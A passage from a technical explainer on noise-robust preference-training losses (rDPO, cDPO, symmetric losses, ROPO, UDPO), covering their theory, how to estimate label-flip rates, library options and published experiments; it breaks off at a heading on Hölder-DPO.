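The discount depends on the model's learned preferences being at least somewhat reliable. If the model has confidently learned a wrong preference, the in-likelihood loss will discount the correct labels that could have changed it, while rDPO will not. In DPO this risk is smallest at the start, when the trained model is identical to its reference, every margin is zero, and all labels have the same weight of 0.4. Discounting begins only after the model has learned something from the data. The discounting also makes the in-likelihood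 loss non-convex in the margin, and training can get stuck in a poor solution. The rDPO loss is convex in the margin, by a condition that Natarajan and colleagues prove for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss.

### A loss with no lower bound

The DPO loss on a pair, L(z), falls towards zero as the margin z grows, but never below it. The rDPO loss, L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), has no lower bound because its second term keeps falling at a constant rate. With ε = 0.1, the loss on one pair is −0.33 at a margin of 3 and −1.25 at a margin of 10. A network that can memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering its training loss by widening their margins, whether the labels are right or flipped.

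Enough conflicting labels prevent this. Suppose ten annotators judge the pair in the running example, where ε = 0.2. The rDPO loss over their ten labels has a minimum at a finite margin only if the share of votes for each response lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. If nine of them choose the first response, the formula for the clean probability gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.17, which is not a valid probability, and the loss falls without limit. Nine or more votes for the first response would occur 22% of the time. With a single label, the share is always 0 or 1, so the loss on the pair never has a minimum. In practice, rDPO is restrained because pairs share parameters, so widening one margin disturbs others, and because training ends after a limited number of steps.

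The theory mostly avoids the problem by assumption. Natarajan and colleagues state their lemma for bounded losses, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the model's parameters, which also bounds the margins. Patrini and colleagues mention that backward-corrected losses can become negative but treat this as minor.

The corrected loss lacks a lower bound because the correction is combined with the log loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying the correction to other preference losses too, including IPO, whose loss is (z − ½)². The corrected IPO loss is z² + ¼ − z/(1 − 2ε), which is minimized at z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). The target margin rises from 0.5 with no flips to 0.63 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 2.5 at 0.4, and training on a single pair still stops at that margin. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold. This loss is harder to correct because the corrected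 version is generally not convex, a result that Natarajan and colleagues credit to a 2009 paper by Stempfel and Ralaivola.

The in-likelihood loss stays between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, or 0.11 and 2.30 at ε = 0.1. It can still overfit, because the loss on a single label keeps falling slowly towards the lower limit. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a remedy for classifiers trained with forward correction. Noisy labels set a floor on the average loss that any model can achieve, so a training loss below that floor means the model is memorising flips. The method stops the training loss from falling below the floor. With 20% flips, the floor is 0.50 even if every clean preference is certain. The floor is higher for preference data because honest judgements also vary, and for the pair in the running example it is the 0.573 found above. A developer would have to estimate how much this variation raises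 the floor.

### The two corrections side by side

Patrini and colleagues gave both corrections the true flip probabilities, and forward correction usually did better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they moved 20% of the labels to other categories at random. A 14-layer network then classified 83.7% of test images correctly without correction, 81.5% with backward correction and 85.6% with forward correction. On a version with 100 categories, where they moved 60% of the labels to a similar category, the figures were 17.1%, 36.8% and 68.4%.

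Their closest test to preference labels has two categories, positive and negative film reviews, with 10% of labels flipped in each direction. Here the gap between the two corrections nearly disappears. With one network, both reached 85.3%, against 84.6% for the uncorrected loss. With another, backward correction scored 84.3%, forward correction 85.0% and the uncorrected loss 85.2%. Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction does worse because inverting the matrix causes numerical problems, or because it changes the loss so drastically that optimisation becomes harder. Inverting a two-by-two matrix amounts to dividing by 1 − 2ε, which is harmless unless ε is close to one half, so the results with ten and 100 categories probably overstate rDPO's disadvantage.

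Luo and colleagues compared rDPO with the in-likelihood correction on simulated preferences. They used a linear model with known parameters, flipped 10 to 40% of the labels at random, repeated each setting 100 times and tuned every method on clean validation data. The average error in the estimated parameters, relative to their true size, was 0.632 for the standard loss, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.385 for the in-likelihood correction.

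Most of that gain comes from estimating the length of the parameter vector more accurately. The vector's direction determines which response ranks higher, and its angle from the true vector averaged 0.383 with both the standard loss and rDPO. The in-likelihood correction reduced that angle only to 0.374. rDPO mainly restores the margins that uniform flips shrink, and a lower β does part of this without an estimate of ε.

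The in-likelihood correction works better than rDPO when the errors fall on easy pairs. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. The average angle was 0.150 for the standard loss, 0.147 for rDPO and 0.093 for the in-likelihood correction, compared with 0.078 for a model given the correct labels. Both corrections assume uniform flips, which is false here, but the in-likelihood loss gives less weight to labels that contradict a large margin, and such labels are almost certainly wrong.

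### What the rDPO theorem guarantees

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the parameters that rDPO learns and the best ones is at most proportional to

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

with d parameters and n pairs as before, and γ the smallest slope of the sigmoid at any margin that the model can reach. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is also the distance between the two rDPO targets. At ε = 0.1 they are 1.125 for the labelled winner and −0.125 for the loser, 1.25 apart, where DPO's targets are 1 apart. Each label therefore moves the gradient 1.25 times as far, and the noise in the average grows accordingly. Since that noise shrinks with the square root of n, keeping the bound fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is where the factor of 25 at 40% flips comes from. By this measure, 10,000 such labels give the same guarantee as 400 clean ones.

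The flips themselves cause this increase in error. Zhou and colleagues note that the factor matches a known lower bound, so no method, including the in-likelihood correction, can avoid it in the worst case. The theorem bounds the error of rDPO but not of DPO, so it does not show that rDPO beats DPO on flipped labels.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- **The flips.** The rate ε is known, below one half and the same for every pair, and honest judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model.
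- **Bounded parameters.** The constant 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest margin the model can reach. If margins can reach 5, it is already about 150.
- **A simple model.** The cleanest version covers log-linear models, in which a response's score is a linear function of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a network. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also treat smooth neural networks, but the bound then contains a term that more data does not remove.
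- **Coverage.** The reference model's responses have to vary in every direction of the feature space, or the data says nothing about some of the parameters.

When the sampled pairs cover the features poorly, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues can guarantee only that the shortfall in reward shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues improve the rate to n^(−1/2) for the same algorithm and the same random flips, which reduces this to four times as much data.

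Zhou and colleagues also point out that the flip rate is known when a system adds the noise itself to protect annotators' privacy. The system reverses each answer at random with a probability chosen in advance, a survey technique from the 1960s called randomised response. Each label then reveals little about the person who gave it, and the correction recovers the overall preference.

Unlike random flipping, deliberate tampering adds an error to the guarantee that more data does not remove. If an adversary can inspect the data and change a fraction α of the labels, this error grows with √α in general and with α when coverage is good. If the tampering comes before the random flips, the correction undoes the flips and the tampered labels keep their original influence. The correction magnifies any later tampering by 1/(1 − 2ε) in the bound, as it does every other label.

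### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

The experiments that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024 used models that are small by current standards. The film-review test with 40% flips, described above for label smoothing, also covered the corrected losses. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of a review from IMDb, a film database. The PPO row is for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, where the smoothing or correction applies to the reward model's loss.

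| Training method | Standard loss | Smoothed | Corrected | Standard loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The corrected losses did best in both rows, and rDPO matched training on clean labels. rDPO was also steadier during training than DPO. It scored 0.99 at all five checks, while DPO fell from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400, then rose to 0.88. IPO finished at 0.82 and SLiC at 0.90. The comparison did not include the in-likelihood loss, which the paper derives and then sets aside.

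The test suits rDPO unusually well. The experimenters flipped labels uniformly, at a rate they set. The same classifier determined the clean labels and scored the results, and the experimenters dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. Every clean preference was therefore certain, so training on clean labels would also raise the margins indefinitely, and a loss that does this causes no visible harm here. The sentiment score also does not measure whether the reviews got worse in other respects. And if 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are roughly as informative as 400 clean ones, a score of 0.99 suggests that the task needs very little data.

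The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, whose flip rate is unknown. A judge compared the model's responses with the ones annotators had chosen, and the results are given as the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge, the improvement was 45.78% with DPO, 39.16% with cDPO and 51.20% with rDPO. For GPT-2 Large, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as judge, it was 22.20%, 18.34% and 24.32%. rDPO improved most and cDPO least in both cases, but the differences between DPO and rDPO are modest and the table has no error bars. In later tests by Luo and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rDPO with the true flip rate recovered only part of what DPO lost to flips.

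Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose the flip rate ε for the dialogue test by training rDPO with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They kept 0.1 because the model trained with it ranked the most pairs correctly in a subset of the test data. They then used the same value for cDPO without a separate search.

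## Where the flip rate comes from and what happens when it is wrong

rDPO needs a value for ε before training starts. A system that adds the noise itself, as in the privacy case, knows this value. Everyone else has to estimate it, and ordinary preference data contains little information about it.

### Why the labels do not reveal it

In the running example, a clean probability of 0.9 and a flip rate ε of 0.2 produce an observed probability of 0.74. So do a clean probability of 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, and a clean probability of 0.74 with no flips. Even if a thousand annotators labelled the pair and the developer could estimate the 0.74 accurately, ε could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.26. With one label per pair, the developer can't accurately estimate even the observed probability. A surprising label may be a flip on a clear-cut pair or an honest minority judgement on a close one.

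Im and Li compare uniform flips with what they call uncertain labels, where the chance of choosing the better response is σ(reward gap/ω). A larger ω moves every judgement closer to a coin toss, but nothing reverses a label afterwards. The two kinds of noise can produce the same share of wrong-looking labels, so counting those labels cannot distinguish them. For their experiments, Im and Li searched for the ω that matched the share produced by each flip rate. On one dataset an ω of 3.7 matched 20% flips, while on another, with clearer preferences, matching that rate took an ω of 20.25.

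Estimating ε therefore requires an assumption about the true preferences. One option is to assume that the better response is certain for some pairs, such as a correct answer against gibberish. Uniform flips keep every observed probability between ε and 1 − ε, and certain pairs reach these limits, so if 95% of their labels name the better response, ε is 0.05. Patrini and colleagues similarly estimate flip rates for image labels from a network's predictions on the images it classifies most confidently. For preferences, the developer has to choose the certain pairs without looking at their labels, because keeping only pairs that look correctly labelled would leave out the flips.

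The flip rate ε can also be estimated from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with an observed probability of 0.74. Without flips, A should beat C 89% of the time. A flip rate of 0.1 lowers this to 85%, and a rate of 0.2 lowers it to 79%. The shortfall from 89% gives ε if the model holds exactly, but differences in taste between annotators can also cause a shortfall.

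Spotting individual flips during training is no easier. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model must be to its best fit before a flipped label is sure to have a higher DPO loss than a correct one. With a flip rate of 0.3 and clean probabilities of 0.6, the model's probabilities must be within 0.04 of their best values, which is hard for a half-trained model to achieve. With a flip rate of 0.2 and clean probabilities of 0.9, they need only be within 0.24.

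### Tuning on held-out labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate ε is known, and they recommend choosing it by cross-validation in practice. They chose a rate of 0.1 for Anthropic's dialogue data by comparing accuracy on held-out pairs.

The held-out labels contain flips too. If a model ranks a share A of pairs correctly by clean labels, uniform flips at rate ε change its measured accuracy to ε + (1 − 2ε)A. The better model still scores higher, although at a flip rate of 0.2 a five-point advantage shrinks to three points. Held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to choose the assumed flip rate, but the value it favours is not an estimate of the true rate. With unlimited data and a flexible model, training with any assumed rate below one half would produce the same ranking of the pairs. With limited data, a low assumed rate may score best because high rates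 amplify the noise in the gradient.

They also tried no value below 0.1, so an even lower one might have done better. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in this dataset are noisy. Such estimates are consistent with a tuned value of 0.1 because they come largely from disagreement between labels and models, and some of that disagreement reflects honest minority judgements.

Validation loss would be a worse guide than accuracy for choosing the assumed flip rate ε. The rDPO loss is L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), where z is the margin, so for any model with a positive average margin it falls as ε rises. Picking the lowest loss would favour the largest ε in the search, whatever the true rate.

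### Checking a sample by hand

An expert can estimate ε by re-judging a random sample of pairs and calculating the share of recorded labels they reject. If the true rate is 0.2, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 0.14 to 0.26 with 200 pairs and 0.175 to 0.225 with 1,000 pairs.

Honest disagreement inflates the estimated flip rate, and a larger sample does not remove this bias. In the running example, an expert who always picks the higher-reward response rejects 26% of labels, and 8 percentage points of that are honest minority judgements. An expert whose own choices vary as much as other people's rejects 31%. Checking only clear-cut pairs reduces the bias, but annotators may also make fewer mistakes on those pairs.

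### Asking two annotators

Suppose that two annotators would give the same honest judgement on every pair, and that each label then flips independently with probability ε. The two labels agree if neither flips or both do, which has probability

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

If the measured agreement is A, then ε = [1 − √(2A − 1)]/2. The summarisation labellers agreed 72% of the time, so their ε is about 0.17.

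This is too high if some of the disagreement is genuine. When honest judgements vary, agreement on a pair is ½ + 2(1 − 2ε)²(P* − ½)², and many combinations of flips and honest disagreement produce the same figure. If every pair had the same clean probability, each row below would give 72% agreement:

| Flip rate ε | Clean probability P* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.97 |
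| 0.17 | 1.00 |

Shared mistakes bias the estimated flip rate downwards. If length misleads both annotators on the same 20% of pairs, they agree on all of those pairs, and the formula counts none of them as flipped.

Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste between annotators. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions for the Bradley-Terry model, a careful annotator would always give the same answer, so any change would come from a flip. In practice, people may remember their first answer or repeat a mistake. *RE-PO* relaxes the assumption that everyone is equally careless by estimating each annotator's reliability separately.

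### Training with the wrong rate

Let ε′ be the rate that the developer assumes. The rDPO target for the first response is (1 − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′) when the label favours it and −ε′/(1 − 2ε′) when the label favours the other. The label favours the first response with probability p̃, so the average target, and the probability that rDPO learns, is

[p̃(1 − ε′) − (1 − p̃)ε′]/(1 − 2ε′) = (p̃ − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′).

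With an observed probability of 0.74, the results are as follows. The true flip rate is 0.2 and the clean probability is 0.9.

| Assumed rate ε′ | rDPO probability | rDPO margin | cDPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | no limit | 0.60 |

A probability of 1.1 is impossible, so at ε′ = 0.3 the average gradient keeps pushing the margin up with a weight of at least 0.1, however large the margin is. The in-likelihood correction has no finite minimum here either, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so the margin rises much more slowly. cDPO cannot fail this way, because a higher assumed rate only moves its target probability closer to 0.5.

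If the developer overestimates the flip rate, rDPO fails first on the pairs with the clearest preferences. It multiplies the distance of each pair's clean probability P* from one half by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′), where ε is the true flip rate and ε′ is the assumed one. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.25, the factor is 1.2, and the margin has no limit on any pair with a clean probability above about 0.92. If the developer assumes 0.3, the threshold drops to about 0.83.

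Overestimating the flip rate also makes training noisier. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate how much random flips make the loss on a pair vary when the assumed rate is correct. Extending their calculation to a wrong rate gives a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))·|z|/(1 − 2ε′). At a margin z of 2 and a true rate ε of 0.2, this is 1.0 for an assumed rate ε′ of 0.1, 1.3 for the correct rate and 4.0 for an assumed rate of 0.4.

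Underestimating the flip rate is safer than overestimating it. It leaves the model somewhere between plain DPO and the clean preference, and a lower β can make up part of the missing margin. But the agreement formula overestimates the rate whenever people honestly disagree, because it counts all disagreement as error. In the running example, two annotators agree 61.5% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.26. rDPO then removes all the disagreement and learns a preference of (0.74 − 0.26)/0.48 = 1, which is complete certainty. In a dataset with a mixture of pairs, this happens to every pair that is more clear-cut than the typical one. A rate calculated from agreement is better used as an upper limit, and it is one only if annotators do not share mistakes.

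### How well uncorrected losses cope

A developer who mainly needs the right ranking may not need ε. Im and Li study DPO, IPO and SLiC without noise correction and measure the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In their simplified setting, the model's final-layer representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, and the two clusters call for opposite single-token answers.

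At the start of training every margin is zero, so every label has the same weight and the first update is a sum with one contribution per label. Uniform flips reverse a share ε of these contributions. On average this multiplies the sum by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, which determines the ranking. The sampling noise does not shrink, so the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the rDPO guarantee. It also grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed.

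Their theorem bounds the share of wrong rankings by c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The bound holds with high probability if training stops early and ε is below one half by an amount of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs. A similar result holds for uncertain labels.

The theorem's full conditions are far from those found in practice. If 2φ is the angle between the cluster centres and N is the number of pairs, they require cos φ to be less than γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always below 0.2, and tan φ to be at most √(log N). Both can hold only if there are more than 26 billion pairs and the centres are at least 157 degrees apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured distance between the centres was at most 18.3, while the representations had an average length of about 140. If both figures are on the same scale, the angle between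 the centres is about 8 degrees. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how accuracy declines than for setting a tolerable flip rate.

The experiments show the predicted pattern. In simulations with 512 dimensions and 200 to 2,000 pairs, accuracy held up better at high flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger. Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama models on Anthropic's collections of statements that probe a model's traits, raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and averaging ten runs. For "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning deals between parties that cannot communicate, the cluster centres were 18.3 apart in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy stayed high over a wider range of flip rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50% as the flip rate rose. Uncertain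 labels produced similar trends.

The instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model had the largest separations, 7.2 and 19.5, and was the most robust. A 3-billion-parameter model had the smallest, 3.3 and 10.3, and was the least robust. Three models are too few to tell whether separation, size or instruction tuning caused the difference in robustness.

Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-aware loss when separation is poor, but they did not test any such loss. Their accuracy measure also does not reflect the size of the margins, and rDPO mainly restores that size.

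### What training libraries offer

Hugging Face's TRL uses the standard DPO loss by default, which makes no allowance for flips. The current documentation lists 15 loss types, including rDPO under the name `robust`, but not the in-likelihood correction. For `robust`, `label_smoothing` sets one flip rate for the whole dataset, and the documentation gives 0.1 as a typical value recommended by the rDPO paper. The EXO loss also uses `label_smoothing`, with a recommended value of 0.001.

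According to Hugging Face's earlier documentation, the argument turned on cDPO. The current page no longer mentions cDPO, so an old script that sets the argument to 0.1 and keeps the default loss may train with plain DPO after an upgrade. TRL also inherits `label_smoothing_factor`, which smooths ordinary token predictions and is unrelated to preference flips.

*DPOLoss* in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, also has a `label_smoothing` argument that defaults to 0. EasyDeL, a third library, uses the same default and also offers a `robust` loss. EasyDeL's help text describes label smoothing as a way to prevent overconfidence. It does this in cDPO, but if EasyDeL uses the argument as TRL does, a higher value makes a model trained with `robust` more confident.

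## Losses that need no flip rate

Ordinary preference data gives little basis for estimating the flip rate, and an overestimate can make rDPO's margins grow without limit. An alternative is a loss whose minimum does not move under uniform flips at any rate below one half.

### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values for a label and for the opposite label add up to a constant K at every margin z:

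ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K.

The standard example of a symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), which is the probability that the model gives to the labelled loser. It is symmetric because σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1 at every margin z. The DPO loss is not symmetric, because its values at z and −z add up to 1.39 when z is 0 and 3.10 when z is 3.

Suppose the honest judgement on a pair corresponds to a margin of z, and a flip reverses it with probability ε. The expected loss is

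(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)]
= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

With 20% flips, the average sigmoid loss is therefore 0.6 times its clean value, plus 0.2. This holds for every model, so the model with the lowest average loss on flipped labels also has the lowest on clean ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits the idea to Ghosh and colleagues' 2015 and 2017 work on classifiers.

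Applying the rDPO correction to a symmetric loss gives [ℓ(z) − εK]/(1 − 2ε), which is the same loss shifted and scaled by constants, so the correction would do no more than raise the learning rate. Flips still increase the number of pairs needed as much as before, in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the DPO loss with symmetric losses, in a method called SymPO. Besides the sigmoid loss, the paper considers the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1, and the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, where z is the margin. Only the unhinged loss is convex. A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) for some constant K, so if it is convex it is also concave, and must be a straight line. The unhinged loss therefore has no lower bound. rDPO has the same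 weakness and, suitably rescaled, approaches the unhinged loss as ε nears one half. The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded, but training with them can get stuck in a poor solution.

### Flips that depend on the direction of the label

An annotator may favour whichever response comes first. Suppose they wrongly choose the first response in 30% of the pairs where the second is better, and wrongly choose the second in 10% of the pairs where the first is better. These flips are not uniform, but swapping the two responses along with the label doesn't change the margin or the loss. If the order of the responses is random, each pair is equally likely to have either error rate, and the effect is the same as uniform flips at 20%.

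Nishimori and colleagues state as a lemma that two error rates, one for each position of the better response, are equivalent to a single uniform rate when the score changes sign if the responses are swapped, as a difference between two rewards does. The uniform rate is the average of the two error rates, weighted by how often each position holds the better response. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs and errors occur only in the other 20%, at a rate of 50%, the equivalent uniform rate is 10%.

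The reduction requires the order of the responses to be unrelated to their content. It can fail in the case Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate it, where an annotator favours GPT-4's responses over those of an older model. Suppose the annotator wrongly prefers GPT-4's response in 40% of the cases where it is worse and never makes the opposite mistake. If GPT-4's response has a clean probability of 0.3 of being preferred, its observed probability is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, so the worse response comes out ahead. Shuffling the positions does not help, because the errors depend on which model wrote the response. Nishimori and colleagues leave such pair-dependent flips to future work.

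Their main guarantee is that the trained model earns a higher expected true reward than the reference model. It assumes that annotators favour the higher-reward response more than half the time before any labels are flipped, that the data is unlimited and covers every possible pair of responses, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. Under these conditions, the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, which is enough to ensure the improvement.

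Uniform label flips at a rate below one half do not change plain DPO's ranking either. Any advantage of symmetric losses therefore has to come from cases outside the guarantee, where data is limited or the model is too simple to fit every pair.

### All or nothing

If a share p̃ of labels favours the first response, the expected sigmoid loss on the pair is

p̃ − (2p̃ − 1)σ(z).

For any p̃ above one half, this expected loss falls linearly as σ(z) rises, so it is lowest when the model is certain. A 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore have the same optimum. In the running example, the clean probability is 0.9, plain DPO learns 0.74, and the sigmoid loss pushes the model toward 1. Liang and colleagues prove this result and present it as evidence that the loss tolerates noise. Flips don't change the optimum because it depends only on which response has the majority.

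If 49% of people prefer a short answer and 51% a long one, a model fully trained with a sigmoid loss would treat the long answer as better for everyone. More annotators would not help, since even a thousand votes split 51 to 49 give no finite target for the margin. In DPO, a close vote keeps the model near its reference on that pair, whereas with a sigmoid loss only stopping training does. A short run preserves some information about the strength of a preference, because the average gradient on a 99% preference is 49 times as large as on a 51% preference at the same margin.

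Symmetric losses also cause a problem for reward models. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric loss recovers the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes when it trades a small improvement on many prompts against a large decline on a few.

The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.045 at −3 and 0.007 at −5. DPO's weight at −5 is 0.99. Like the in-likelihood correction, the sigmoid loss therefore gives almost no weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, whether they are right or wrong. A model that generally scores long responses higher will learn little from correct labels that favour short ones.

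### Tests of the sigmoid and ramp losses

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where a larger digit has a higher reward. They drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model and flipped some of them. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model identified the larger digit, averaged over five runs. DPO uses the logistic loss.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
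|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

Training lasted 100 epochs, which gave the model trained with the logistic loss ample time to memorise wrong labels. The unhinged loss satisfies the symmetry condition as exactly as the other two losses do, but it did far worse, so the condition alone does not explain their success. The vanishing gradients of those two losses probably matter as much.

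The differences were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compared its responses with reference responses. On UltraFeedback with 40% added flips, the win rate was 60.7% with the sigmoid loss, 55.5% with DPO and 55.2% with rDPO, even though rDPO used the true rate of added flips. The sigmoid loss already led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips, so more than half of its advantage at 40% did not depend on the added flips. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it led DPO by 1.3 points without added flips and by 2.5 points with 40%. The significance tests cover ten rounds of sampling responses but not variation between training runs.

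### ROPO: DPO plus a sigmoid term

Liang and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing optimum by keeping some of the DPO loss. Their ROPO loss is

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log σ(z) + ασ(−z)],

where α sets the weight of the sigmoid term relative to the DPO term. The factor in front scales the largest gradient weight to 1. The gradient weight is

[4α/(1 + α)²] × σ(−z)[1 + ασ(z)].

At the main setting of α = 14, the weight peaks near a margin of −0.1 and falls to 0.39 at −3. It never drops below about 0.25, however strongly the model contradicts the label. Correct labels can therefore still overturn a mistaken preference, but flipped labels also keep some influence.

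The DPO term also gives each contested pair a finite target. With α = 14 and no flips, ROPO learns a probability of 0.58 for a 51% preference and 0.99 for a 90% preference. The learned preferences are stronger than the true ones but remain distinguishable. Liang and colleagues suggest that these softer probabilities may help to avoid discrimination against minorities. However, the DPO term also means that flips move the optimum again. In the running example, ROPO learns 0.965 from flipped labels and 0.992 from clean ones.

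ROPO combines its loss with filtering. It alternates between training and removing the pairs with the highest loss, by default 20% of the data. For each removed pair, it samples new responses to the prompt and builds candidate pairs in which an original response is preferred to a new one. It then adds the candidate with the lowest loss, so the prompt stays in the training data. In the published ablation, adding filtering improved results over the loss alone.

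To test the filter, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with artificial flips and examined the fifth of pairs with the highest loss. Flipped labels made up 60% of this group under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. Four in ten of the pairs the filter would remove had therefore not been flipped, although some of those may have been mislabeled in the original annotation.

Liang and colleagues attribute ROPO's better detection to the sigmoid term. At its optimum every probability is 0 or 1, so a model within 0.5 of the optimum still gives flipped labels a higher loss than correct ones. DPO's optimum can lie close to one half, where a much smaller error can reverse that order. But the DPO, sigmoid and ROPO losses all fall steadily as the margin rises, so for any one model they rank the pairs in the same order. The improvement from 34% to 60% must therefore come from what the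 model learned during training. Under DPO, the gap between the losses on flipped and unflipped labels narrowed as training went on, as expected if the model was memorising the flips.

### UDPO: a flip rate set deliberately high

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proposes a loss called UDPO, with a version for reward models. It has one adjustable number, a, between 0 and 1:

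−log[(eᶻ + a)/(eᶻ + 1)].

If a = ε/(1 − ε), this loss equals the in-likelihood correction minus a constant, so the two have identical gradients. The new part is the advice on choosing a. The paper treats a as a setting to tune and proves that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. It recommends a = 0.8, which corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44%.

The proof assumes that every clean preference is certain. The ideal margin is then infinite, and overestimating the flip rate also leads to an infinite margin. When honest people disagree, however, overestimation exaggerates their preferences, as it does with rDPO. At a = 0.8, the loss drives the model to certainty on every pair with an observed probability above 0.56, including the pair in the running example.

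Another way to write the loss shows why:

−log[1 − (1 − a)σ(−z)].

At a = 0 this is the DPO loss. As a approaches 1, it becomes (1 − a)σ(−z), a scaled-down sigmoid loss. A high setting therefore tolerates an unknown flip rate, as the sigmoid loss does, but loses nearly as much preference strength. It also shrinks the gradient, whose largest weight is 0.056 at a = 0.8. A normalised version, α-UDPO, multiplies the loss by about 18 at this setting, which restores the largest weight to 1.

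The experiments compared UDPO with several other losses on Anthropic's helpfulness data and Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% and 40% added flips. GPT-5 judged each trained model against the model before preference training. The table shows win rates averaged over the six conditions. Dr. DPO, one of the baselines, reduces the weight of pairs with a high loss.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
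| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% |

UDPO's lead over DPO is large, but its lead over the best alternative is 0.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Part of the lead over DPO probably reflects less overfitting during three epochs of training. On summaries without added flips, IPO, which makes no allowance for wrong labels, raised the Llama model's win rate from 72.2% to 86.5%. UDPO reached 86.3%. The experimenters searched for the best setting of each robust loss at each noise level. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer who doesn't know the quality of their data would need some way to choose the setting.

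On UltraFeedback, with no added flips, UDPO raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3% to 60.6% for Qwen-3-8B. When flips averaged 40% and were more common on pairs with similar rewards, Qwen-3-1.7B reached 68.0% with UDPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 56.4% with DPO. With 40% uniform flips, three human judges checking 100 prompts gave UDPO a 5-point advantage over DPO, compared with 9 points from GPT-5.

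The reward-model version also improved the results of reinforcement learning. With 40% of the labels flipped in the reward model's training data, the final Qwen-3-1.7B model beat its starting point on 56.5% of prompts, compared with 48.5% when the reward model was trained with the standard loss.

### Hölder-DPO's loss

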